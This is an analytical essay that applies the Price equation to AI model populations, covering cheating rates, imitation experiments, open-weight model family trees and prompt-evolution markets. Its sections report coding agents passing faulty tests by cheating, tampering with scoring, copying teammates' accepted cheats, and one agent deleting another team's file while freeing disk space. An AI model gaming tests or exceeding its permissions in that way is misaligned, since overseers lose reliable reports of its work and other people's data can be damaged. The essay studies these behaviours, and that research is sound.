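
Suppose two families of coding agents are equally common. Family A cheats in 10% of runs and family B in 30%, where cheating means passing a test by exploiting a flaw in it. A year later, B has grown to 60% of the population, and developers have redesigned both families to cheat less.

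| | Share | Cheating rate | Growth term | Within-lineage term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 50% → 40% | 10% → 8% | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Family B | 50% → 60% | 30% → 24% | +3.0 | −3.6 |
| Both | 100% | 20% → 17.6% | +2.0 | −4.4 |

B's growth added 2 percentage points to the average and redesign removed 4.4, so the average fell by 2.4 points.

Biologists usually write the growth term as a covariance, which measures how far two quantities vary together. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, defines a parent's fitness as its final share divided by its initial share, which gives 0.8 for A and 1.2 for B. The covariance is the average of fitness times cheating rate, (0.8 × 10 + 1.2 × 30)/2 = 22, minus the average fitness times the average cheating rate, 1 × 20 = 20. The result is 2, the same as the growth term. Gardner defines selection as this covariance and calls the rest of the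 change "transmission".

The equation follows from the definitions of its symbols, so no data can contradict it. Gardner recounts that critics have compared it to a footballer's statement that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. He replies that this is what a child learning the game needs to know. Researchers can likewise use the equation to identify which quantities to measure, but it does not predict next year's cheating rate.

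Demographers use the same arithmetic to split differences in mortality, and economists use it to split differences in wages. Frank shows that both methods come from the rule for the change in a product. For example, one town can have a higher death rate than another because its residents are older or because people of the same age die more often there.

### Selection can favor cheating while cheating declines

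In the example, selection favored the family that cheats more, yet cheating became less common. If nobody had redesigned the agents, the average cheating rate would have risen to 22%. If the families had stayed equally common, redesign would have lowered it to 16%.

Human culture can behave the same way. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated populations of 1,000 singers for 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five older ones. Songs became simpler in all three of his scenarios:

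- Singers with simple songs attracted more learners, who reproduced the songs accurately on average.
- Learners picked their teachers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more predictable.
- Singers with complex songs attracted more learners, but the learners simplified the songs by more than this preference could make up for.

Selection favored simple songs in one scenario, was absent in another and favored complex songs in the third. The three graphs of average complexity look almost identical, so a researcher could not tell the scenarios apart from the averages alone.

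Nettle argues that biologists can often infer selection from steady change because DNA copying is accurate and mutations are not directed toward useful results, so the transmission term is usually close to zero. The term is rarely close to zero in culture, because people reshape what they learn. Frontier models are like culture in that developers redesign each one.

Improvements in behavior, such as the rising alignment scores Boudry cites, are therefore weak evidence against selection. In the example, scores would improve in both families while buyers moved towards the worse one. Hendrycks's premise that selection dominates AI development is a claim about the relative size of the two terms. In the example, it would be false for cheating, because redesign had more than twice the effect of growth.

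The growth term matters most if redesign stops. If B's fitness stays at 1.5 times A's for another year and developers make no further changes, B's share would rise to 69%, and average cheating would go back up from 17.6% to 19.1%. This forecast assumes that B keeps its advantage, which can't be derived from the Price equation.

### How the grouping changes the answer

The growth term depends on what the researcher counts as a family. Suppose family B consists of two versions that were equally common at the start, one cheating in 40% of runs and the other in 20%. B's cheating rate could fall from 30% to 24% without any redesign if users moved to the version that cheats less until it made up 80% of the family.

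If the researcher treats A and the two versions of B as three separate lineages, the growth term changes from +2 to −1.6, because buyers favored the family that cheats more but, within that family, the version that cheats less. The within-lineage term shrinks from −4.4 to −0.8, and the remaining −0.8 is the effect of redesigning A. Both calculations are correct, so a researcher who chose the grouping after seeing the results could report selection in either direction. Reporting both levels avoids this problem, much as biologists separate selection between groups from selection within them.

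The exact split also depends on how the covariance is calculated. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* uses the offspring's trait instead of the parent's. In the original example, this gives a growth term of +1.6 and a within-lineage term of −4. The 0.4-point difference arises because the family that grew was also the one whose cheating fell further, and either term can include this joint effect. When the two conventions give growth terms with opposite signs, the direction of selection is unclear from the data.

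Gardner's derivation links each member of the later population to one parent in the earlier one. A company's first model may have no parent there, and would then need separate treatment. If a new model that cheats in 50% of runs took 10% of the market in the example, the average would be 20.8% instead of 17.6%, and the extra 3.2 points would belong to neither term. A model made by merging several others has more than one parent, so the researcher has to divide it among them.

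Finally, the within-lineage term includes every evolutionary process other than selection, as Frank (2012) notes in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*. In the example, all 4.4 points came from redesign by assumption. With real systems, the term could also include learning, imitation and biased editing, and a researcher would need the developers' records to tell these causes apart.

### Selection of a trait and selection for it

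A positive growth term means that families with more of the trait grew faster, but it doesn't show that the trait was the reason. With only two families, B could have grown by luck or because it was cheaper. Frank (2026) stresses that the split only describes change and that drawing causal conclusions from it requires further assumptions.

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished selection *of* from selection *for*. He described a toy in which balls fall through layers of ever smaller holes. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and all of them happen to be green. There is selection *of* green balls, because they end up at the bottom, but selection *for* small size, because their size lets them through. Painting the balls another color would not change which ones reached the bottom.

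If buyers choose family B for its low price, there is selection of cheating but not selection for it, because cheating is only correlated with the low price. If they choose B because its code passes more tests, and it passes them by cheating, there is selection for cheating. This can happen even when every buyer would object to the cheating if they knew, so selection for a trait does not imply demand for it.

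A natural experiment could separate these cases if something changed the benefit of cheating but not the models. For example, one coding platform might start checking submissions with hidden tests, which agents can't see and so can't easily exploit, while a similar platform keeps its old tests. Suppose B's fitness is 1.5 times A's on both platforms before the change. If that ratio then falls to 1.1 on the platform with hidden tests and stays at 1.5 on the other, most of B's advantage depended on cheating. If it stays at 1.5 on both, price or some other trait explains B's growth.

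The comparison works only if the platform's reason for adopting hidden tests was unrelated to B's prospects there. If it adopted them because customers were already leaving B, B's share would have fallen anyway. The researcher should also check that the hidden tests do not reject B's honest code more often than A's, since this would hurt B for a different reason.

### Cheating that spreads by imitation

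A behavior can also spread quickly without anyone redesigning a model or any model gaining users. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents based on six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem where one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade code tailored to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents that broke these rules to pass the faulty test counted as cheats.

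Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record that showed everyone's code from the previous round and whether each submission was accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had no one to imitate, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it.

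The label had a large effect, but rejecting a cheat did not stop it from spreading. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, and 68% still did so when told in an added line that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. A label can act as permission, and agents also see a working method in the code.

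Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network had one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, and every agent saw the latest code of six neighbors, without labels. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share of cheaters reached only 12%.

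In the Price equation, this entire 19-point rise falls under the within-lineage term. Each place in the network held one agent in every round, so no agent left more copies than another, and the models' parameters never changed. The rise therefore counts as learning rather than selection under the definitions used here.

A defender of selection could treat pieces of code, rather than agents, as the population. Nettle measures a singer's cultural fitness by the number of people who learn from that singer, and an accepted cheat would have high fitness by the same measure. But he warns that fitness becomes hard to define when individuals keep influencing one another, as Vaid's networked agents did. Even if this counts as selection among pieces of code, it does not show that people preferentially copy or keep the systems that cheat.

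Cheating carried over to a new problem within one conversation, but it barely passed to a fresh agent. Among agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, none of the 3,055 submissions on a second problem broke the rule. Vaid says it is still an open question whether cheating becomes hereditary when accepted cheats enter a shared memory or training data.

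Imitation can have a larger effect than replacing one model with another. When the record contained no accepted cheat, 17% of GPT-5.6 Terra agents cheated, compared with 44% of Luna agents. Replacing every Terra agent with a Luna agent would therefore raise cheating by 27 percentage points. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating by 41 points among Terra agents, to 58%, and by 52 points among Luna agents, to 96%.

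Imitation and selection predict different patterns in a company's data. If imitation caused a rise in cheating, the rise should be concentrated in teams that share a record that includes cheating, and it should mostly disappear when the same models start again with an empty record. If selection caused it, the company should be using more of the models that cheat more, and those models should still cheat more when tested alone.

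Selection could still act on how readily models imitate. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. If companies kept models like Luna and dropped models like Opus, teams would become more prone to outbreaks of cheating, even if the models behaved equally well alone. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, because another research team found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid planted the initial cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the results do not show how often these outbreaks happen in ordinary use.

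### Cheating rates without shares of use

To apply the Price equation to commercial models, a researcher needs each model's cheating rate and share of use at two dates. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, supplies some of the rates. It reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives further results and says that Gray Swan ran each scenario variant five times. Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. For example, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file another team was still using.

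| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Models clearly differ in how much they cheat, so selection has variation to act on. The table also shows one fairly clear change within a lineage, where cheating fell 10 points from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. The size of the drop is uncertain, because the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

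The tracker doesn't report how much people use each model, and whether cheating is rising or falling overall could depend on these shares. Suppose people used only Claude Opus and Grok 4.7, and Grok had 10% of use when Opus 5 was current. The average cheating rate would have been 17.8%. If Grok's share rose to 20% after Opus 5.5 replaced Opus 5, the average would fall to 13.5%. If its share rose to 40%, the average would rise to 22.8%. The growth term would be positive in both cases, but it would outweigh the improvement in Opus only if Grok's share passed about 29%.

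A researcher cannot fill in earlier dates with rates from a different test. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which reported cheating in all of its capability evaluations. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of the institute's cybersecurity tests and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, according to *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report on the results (茄子, 2026). Gray Swan's benchmark uses different tasks and a different definition of cheating, so GPT-6.2 Sol's rate of 1.1% on that benchmark does not establish a steep fall within the lineage from GPT-5.6 Sol's 12.6%. The researcher would have to run old and new models on the same test.

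Shares of use would have to come from developers, cloud providers or services that pass users' requests on to different models. The shares should be measured in the same unit at both dates, such as completed tasks, because a model that writes longer answers would otherwise seem to gain users. Separate figures for coding, customer service and other uses would help, since a model's cheating rate on programming tasks may not predict its behavior elsewhere. The growth term would still describe only selection by users. To find out whether developers also build on the models that cheat more, a researcher would need to know which models each new one descends from.

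## Reading the family trees of open-weight models

Commercial developers rarely publish full records of which models a new one descends from. For open-weight models, many of these records are public. People who upload a modified model to Hugging Face can name the model they started from, and the site then lists the two as parent and child. Together these links form family trees, with four kinds of descendant:

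- A *fine-tune* is a model that someone has trained further on new data, usually for a particular task.
- An *adapter* is a small set of extra parameters that people run together with the parent model to change its behavior.
- A *quantized* model is a compressed copy that stores the parent's parameters less precisely and so needs less memory.
- A *merge* combines the parameters of two or more parents.

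The family trees of open-weight models are the best natural data on how people copy and vary AI systems. The records list a derivative model's upload date, license and other traits even if nobody ever copied it. Researchers can also download old models and test them, which they often can't do with retired commercial models.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analyzed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One of its family trees starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models in five generations. IBM's model has 18 children, of which five are fine-tunes and 13 are quantized copies. Only two of the fine-tunes have children of their own.

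Most lineages are short, although a few reach nearly 40 generations. The dataset has 191,072 links between a model and its fine-tune. The counts of longer chains imply that 21% of these fine-tunes came from a model that was itself a fine-tune. About 6% have a recorded great-grandparent.

Most fine-tunes also come from a few parent models. In *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) found that 52 of 4,121 base models accounted for 80% of fine-tunes. In the data from Laufer and colleagues, two fine-tunes picked at random have about a 1 in 152 chance of sharing a parent, so drift could be as strong as in an idealized population of 152 models.

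### What derivatives inherit

Laufer and colleagues treated each model's metadata as its DNA. Metadata are short tags that record details such as the model's license, languages and task. To compare two models, they counted the terms in each model's tags, gave rare terms more weight, and calculated how similar the weighted counts were. The score is 1 if two models use the same terms in the same proportions and 0 if they have no terms in common. They also tried two other measures and repeated all three on the models' documentation, with broadly the same results.

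Members of a family resembled each other much more than random pairs did, which is evidence of heredity. But siblings usually resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which is the opposite of what random copying errors would produce. If a parent has ten traits and three of them change at random in each child, a child shares seven traits with its parent but only about five with a sibling. If instead the same two traits change in the same way in every child, plus one more at random, a child still shares seven with its parent but about eight with a sibling.

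The changes therefore have a direction, though some of the resemblance between siblings may come from how models are tagged. Each fine-tune has a tag naming its parent, so siblings share a tag that their parent lacks.

Tags are also only labels, and a test for harmful traits needs evidence that models inherit behavior. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) predicted how 2,934 models would perform on benchmark questions. When they added information about which models descended from which, the correlation between predicted and actual performance rose by up to 7 to 10 percentage points. This shows that derivatives inherit abilities, but a researcher would have to check separately whether they inherit flattery or deception.

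### Traits that change in one direction

Laufer and colleagues then looked at individual traits. Among 320,065 parent-child pairs with recorded licenses, the child's license differed from the parent's in 15%. For 140 pairs drawn from 20 common licenses, they worked out which license more often replaced the other. They found a single order for the 20 licenses in which the later license more often replaced the earlier one in 132 of the 140 pairs (94%), and 84% of the individual changes went from an earlier license to a later one. Restrictive licenses, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models, mostly come early in the order. Apache 2.0, which allows almost any use, comes later, as do several licenses that require derivatives to stay open.

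An ordering that researchers choose to fit the data will match more than half of the directions even if the directions are random. But if all 140 directions were coin tosses, the probability that any ordering would match 132 of them would be less than one in a billion.

On average, a parent's *model card*, the page that describes a model and its uses, is about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derivatives have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Base models often list many languages, while their derivatives tend to list one or a few, most often English.

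Laufer and colleagues infer from these patterns that models are evolving in response to "environmental pressures", which might come from the market or from developers' habits. For example, they suggest that developers' preference for openness is stronger than their fear of legal enforcement, and that the market for English-language products is large.

This inference combines explanations that a test for selection has to separate. If developers habitually change a license when they upload a model, the new license spreads through biased editing or deliberate choice. Selection would require models with permissive licenses to have more derivatives than similar models with restrictive ones. Laufer and colleagues do not make that comparison. They compare parents with their own children, so all the changes they report belong to the within-lineage term of the Price equation. The same changes could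 occur with no differential copying, if every model had exactly one child.

This is clearest in model cards. The phrases about automatic generation appear in the cards of fine-tunes and adapters but not in those of merges and quantized copies. Laufer and colleagues attribute this to the software packages that people use to make fine-tunes and adapters. A default setting in a popular package can change thousands of siblings in the same way.

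Selection may even favor longer cards. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on the site. The median card had 451 words among the most downloaded 10% of models and 234 among the least downloaded 80%. If popular models also have more derivatives, selection works against the shortening of cards. This evidence is indirect, because some developers may expand a card only after their model becomes popular.

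Shorter cards among children don't even show that documentation is getting shorter overall. A model counts as a parent only if someone has built on it, and people often build on models from large companies, which have the resources to write long cards. If companies always wrote long cards and hobbyists always wrote short ones, parents would have longer cards than their children every year, even if the average card length never changed.

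The change in languages also has a simple explanation. Someone who fine-tunes a multilingual model on English customer emails will probably list only English, even if the model can still answer in French.

### Licenses that change against the developer's wishes

Some license changes appear to break the terms of the original model. They are the clearest case in these records of a trait spreading against a developer's intent, which is one possible sign of selection. The Gemma license, for instance, requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, and it prohibits some uses. Gemma derivatives with a different license most often have Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains these conditions. Google stated its intent in writing beforehand, so we don't have to infer it. A new license label doesn't prove a breach, however, since whoever released the derivative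 might still have included the original agreement.

Developers who build software on open-weight models also sometimes drop restrictive license terms. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced models into applications on the code-sharing site GitHub. Developers replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones in 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application.

In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) followed 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. Where every step had a declared license, permissive terms survived from start to finish in 95.1% of cases, but no category of license that imposes obligations survived in more than 7%.

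These figures would look much the same if application developers ignored upstream licenses altogether, so they don't show that permissive licenses are outcompeting restrictive ones. In the 2025 data, 91% of the applications' licenses were permissive. Developers who chose permissive licenses at that rate without looking upstream would preserve permissive terms about 91% of the time by coincidence, and other terms less than 9% of the time. With so little inheritance, selection among licenses would have almost no effect.

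Copyleft licenses, which require derivatives to stay open, are an exception. They were kept in 39% of the steps from model to application, compared with 4% for licenses written for AI models. Jewitt and colleagues point out that programmers have had tools for handling copyleft for decades but have none for enforcing the AI licenses. They think developers probably choose permissive labels because they know how to use them.

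Selection isn't needed to explain the spread of permissive licenses among models either. If 15% of the derivatives of restrictively licensed models switched to a permissive license in each generation, and none switched back, 56% would be permissive after five generations. The changes go against the original developer's wishes, but whoever makes the derivative either chooses the new license or accepts a default. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in *Second Key Update*, an update to the International AI Safety Report, that people have also released many open-weight derivatives with safeguards disabled.

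Selection could still add to the effect. Companies whose lawyers reject restrictive licenses might build only on relabeled models, which would then have more derivatives than siblings that kept the original license. Researchers could check this from public records without running any models.

### What people download

Changes from parent models to their children can also differ from changes in which models people use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. The share of downloads going to models with open-use licenses was about a tenth smaller in 2025 than before, even though derivatives tend to have more permissive licenses than their parents. This can happen if companies keep releasing popular new base models with restrictive licenses, because a new base model has no parent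 and so doesn't appear as a change between parent and child.

Longpre and colleagues also found that three organizations that mainly repackage other developers' models, for example by quantizing them, accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. These organizations decide which models become easy to run on an ordinary computer, so they add a stage of selection. But quantized copies rarely have descendants, so a model can be downloaded very often and have no derivatives.

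In an analysis of the most downloaded models, only 7% of downloads went to models derived from other models in two or more rounds. Lineages long enough for selection to act repeatedly therefore account for a small share of use.

Downloads also depend only partly on how good a model is. In *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026) tested over 2,000 models from four family trees and found rarely downloaded models in every tree that outperformed the popular ones. One descendant of Llama 3.1 8B scored 96.0% on a set of math problems, compared with 83.2% for the best popular version. Over 90% of these overlooked models had no documentation of the relevant strength.

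This shows that users often miss the best model, but it doesn't show how closely downloads follow quality in general. It does suggest that a trait people cannot see on a model's page has little effect on which model they try first. A trait such as flattery could still affect which models they keep using and build on.

### Finding undeclared parents

Naming a parent is optional on Hugging Face, and no one checks whether the named parent is correct. Developers who break a license have a reason to leave the parent out, so the missing links may be concentrated among the models that matter most for a study of licenses.

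*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find a model's parent without access to the model's parameters. Fine-tuning makes a model assign a higher probability to the examples it trained on, and its descendants partly keep this change. If each fine-tune adds one task, a child should differ from its parent mainly on the examples for that task. The method scores every possible parent-child pair by how well it fits this pattern and finds the tree with the highest total score.

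The researchers tested the method on 25 small trees they had built themselves. It named the wrong parent for 26% of models when the researchers had the original training examples, and for 44% when they had only similar ones. Guessing that every model descended directly from the base model was wrong for 68% of models.

Researchers who study open-weight models can reconstruct family trees more accurately because they have the parameters. In the same trees, a method that compared parameters found every link but did not identify which model was the parent. Upload dates can often show this. Each tree had seven or nine models, with no merges and no missing models, so error rates are likely to be higher on Hugging Face.

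Developers can also misreport a model's parentage, either by hiding its parent or by falsely claiming that someone else's model descends from theirs. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method designed to catch both. It checks whether the difference between two models' parameters matches the difference in how they respond to test inputs.

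Errors in identifying parent models tend to hide selection. Suppose flattering models really have 10 more derivatives than plain ones. If a method assigns 26% of derivatives to the wrong parent, and these errors are unrelated to flattery, the measured gap shrinks to about 7.4, or to 5.6 if 44% are wrong.

### Comparing siblings

Comparing siblings could show whether a trait affects how often a model is copied. Siblings start from the same parameters, so differences between base models cannot explain why one has more derivatives than another. Kahana and colleagues compared models within trees for a similar reason, since fine-tunes of the same parent cost the same to run.

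A researcher studying flattery, for example, could measure it as the share of 500 false statements that a model agrees with. They would then pair fine-tunes of the same parent, one flattering and one not.

The pairs must include models that nobody copied. Wu and colleagues dropped models with fewer than two likes, which reduced their sample from 967,002 to 66,909. That was reasonable for their purpose, but here the same filter would remove most of the uncopied models and could hide the effect of the trait.

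Fitness would be the number of fine-tunes that other people make from each model within a year of its release. The time limit matters because older models have had longer to gain derivatives. Bhandari and colleagues model this growth with a formula:

fine-tunes after t months = e^(λ × Φ) − 1

- λ is the model's *relative fitness*.
- Φ is a number that rises from 0 to 1 as the model ages. Two further settings control how soon it rises and how gradually.

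A model with a λ of 3 eventually has about 19 fine-tunes, and one with a λ of 4 has about 54. When Φ is one half, they have 3.5 and 6.4, so early counts understate the difference. The formula fits most base models reasonably well, but for some it gives a λ of 100,000 or more, which is meaningless as a measure of fitness, so it is safer to simply count fine-tunes over a fixed year.

The two models in a pair should also match in size, date and publisher. Size is easy to match because fine-tuning normally leaves the number of parameters unchanged. The researcher could require uploads in the same quarter and exclude anything from before March 2022, since Hugging Face gave all earlier models the same creation date. A well-known company attracts attention whatever its model does, so the best pairs come from the same publisher. Otherwise, the researcher could match publishers by how many derivatives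 their earlier models had.

Other features need checking as well. Wu and colleagues trained a program to tell popular models from unpopular ones using 26 features, such as card length, file size and links to code, none of which measured how the model behaves. Given one of each, the program ranked the popular model higher 86% of the time. If flattering models happened to have longer cards, flattery could look like an advantage when it was not. But the researcher should not match models on likes or downloads after release. If flattery leads to more derivatives by increasing downloads, matching on downloads would hide that effect.

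The study would need many pairs, because the average fine-tune in the data from Laufer and colleagues has only 0.21 recorded fine-tunes of its own. At that rate, 1,000 pairs would have about 430 between them. Suppose the flattering models have 240 and the plain ones 190, an advantage of 26%. If one flattering model has 60 of the 240 and its plain sibling has none, removing that pair leaves 180 against 190, and the advantage disappears. The researcher can estimate how often chance produces a gap of 50 by randomly swapping the labels "flattering" and "plain" within pairs thousands of times.

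Demand could still explain a real advantage, so the researcher would also have to test which version users prefer.

The last step is to test the derivatives for flattery. Suppose the flattering models agree with 60% of false statements and the plain ones with 40%, while their derivatives agree with 50% and 44%. The gap is 20 points between the parents and 6 between the derivatives, so heritability is 6/20, or 0.3. The selection differential is 1.2 points, so the breeder's equation predicts a rise of about a third of a point per generation. Even a 26% advantage would be far too small to explain a rise of 10 points in a year or two.

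## Running evolution experiments with language model agents

In an experiment, a researcher can set the rules for copying and run the same population again under different rules. A researcher who instead studies the family trees of open-weight models has to work out afterwards why people copied one model and not another. Language model agents suit these experiments because a short prompt can change how an agent behaves, and a model can copy and vary the prompt in seconds. The clearest example so far is the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues.

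### A market where agents go bankrupt

All the agents in this market run on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differ only in their system prompts. Each population starts with 20 agents, whose prompts are reworded versions of one short original about answering arithmetic questions. Each agent begins with 1,000 units of currency. A run lasts 25 rounds, and each round has four steps:

1. Every agent gets the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936), and submits an answer.
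2. Each agent earns 100 units for answering and pays any charges.
3. The program removes agents whose balance has fallen below zero.
4. For each removed agent, the program picks one of the five most profitable survivors at random, and Sonnet 4.6 rewrites that survivor's prompt. A new agent starts with the rewritten prompt and 1,000 units.

In the accuracy market, an agent loses 500 units for each wrong answer and nothing for length. In the token market, it loses one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes and nothing for wrong answers. To break even, an agent has to be right 80% of the time in the accuracy market, or use no more than 100 tokens per answer in the token market.

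The agents aren't given any of this information, and the model that rewrites the prompts isn't given the payment rules either. The agents get no feedback and have no memory, so they can't adapt to the market, and the population can change only when new prompts replace old ones.

In a third, neutral condition there are no payments. The program removes two random agents each round and replaces them with rewritten copies of other random agents. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times, with these average results:

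| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding agents with descendants at the end, out of 20 | Final agents in the largest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

The evolved prompts show how the populations changed. In the accuracy market, they included instructions to work step by step and double-check calculations. In the token market, one prompt began "You are a silent calculator" and another included an instruction not to write a single word.

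The lineage counts are direct evidence that some agents were copied more than others. The token market and the neutral condition both replaced about two agents per round, but every final agent descended from a single founder in eight of the ten token-market runs and in none of the neutral runs.

### What the neutral condition adds

Accuracy rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, where nothing favored accurate agents. The increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.117), but ten runs are too few to rule out a substantial mutation bias. Sonnet 4.6 may tend to add instructions that make agents write more and calculate more carefully when it rewrites a prompt.

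Comparing the final rounds with the neutral condition supports crediting selection with three of the four changes in the two markets: higher accuracy in the accuracy market, and lower accuracy and shorter answers in the token market. The comparison doesn't support this for the fourth, the change in answer length in the accuracy market. Those answers ended at 443 tokens, but they reached 383 without selection, and a gap of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.212). Without the neutral condition, a researcher would probably credit selection with all four changes.

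Comparing results with the neutral condition also changes the estimated size of the effects. In the token market, accuracy fell 27 points from its starting value but ended 57 points below the neutral condition. If rewriting does tend to raise accuracy, selection must have offset that increase in addition to causing the 27-point fall.

The comparison is less exact for the accuracy market, where the program replaced only 0.74 agents per round. Prompts there went through fewer rewrites than in the neutral condition, so the neutral condition probably overstates how much rewriting contributed. A better control would pair each market run with a neutral run that removes the same number of agents each round.

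### Why accuracy collapsed

Accuracy fell in the token market because accurate agents tended to write more, even though no rule penalized correct answers. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between average accuracy and average token use was 0.82. Language models tend to do arithmetic better when they write out the steps, so when the market removed agents that wrote a lot, it mostly removed the ones that did the calculation properly.

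The correlation was almost as strong in the neutral condition, at 0.78, so selection did not create it. A researcher could therefore measure which traits go together in a population without selection, and use this to predict which traits a market will change as a side effect. For example, if length and politeness were positively correlated in the neutral runs, the researcher could predict that a market that charges for length would also make agents less polite.

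Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because they already knew that length and accuracy were correlated. Other correlations may be harder to anticipate. If researchers started with an unknown correlation, measured it and then correctly predicted a side effect of selection, that would be stronger evidence that they can use selection arguments to forecast how AI traits change.

### How rewriting changes text without selection

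Other experiments show how strong mutation bias can be. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had a language model modify a small program 300 times in a row and kept every valid version, so there was no selection. They repeated this with 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs. They measured variety by counting structural forms, so programs that differed only in details such as "left" or "right" counted as the same.

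In 87% of these chains, the model produced fewer than 20 forms in 300 steps, while a conventional method that replaces random parts of the program produced about 143. The number of forms depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. The model produced an average of 1.7 forms when asked for "a small mutation" and 140 when asked for "exploratory modifications". The number also depended on the model used. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as one form, and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 225.

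A population of prompts can therefore become more uniform just because a model keeps rewriting them, so uniformity alone is poor evidence of selection. The lineage counts in the simulated market avoid this problem because they record which agent descends from which, not how similar the prompts are. The results also mean a neutral control is valid only if it uses the same model and rewriting instruction as the experiment.

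In *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024) had groups of ten agents write new stories based on their neighbors' stories for ten generations. No story had an advantage, but the stories still grew more alike under every instruction except one that asked for as much difference as possible. They grew alike faster when every agent read every other agent's story. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

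A later study measured where such changes lead. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed 20 texts through chains of 50 rewrites and recorded the texts' toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. They fitted a straight line to the results:

value at the end = I + s × value at the start

If s is 0, every chain ends at the same value, I, wherever it began. If s is 1, the chains keep their initial differences. If s is between 0 and 1, the chains move towards an equilibrium, or *attractor*, at I/(1 − s). Suppose reading difficulty is measured in years of schooling, I is 8 and s is 0.2. A text that starts at 20 ends at 12 and one that starts at 5 ends at 9, so both move towards the attractor at 10.

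Attraction was stronger with more open-ended instructions, and stronger for toxicity than for length. Applying the same method to prompts that flatter to different degrees would show the level at which flattery settles without selection. If flattery in a real prompt library moved towards that level, rewriting alone could explain the change, but if flattery moved past that level or away from it, selection would be a better explanation.

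### Cooperation and selfishness under selection

An early selection experiment lacked a neutral control. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents play a game in which one player gives away some of its resources and another receives double that amount. After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own before joining them in the next game. The experiment ran for ten generations.

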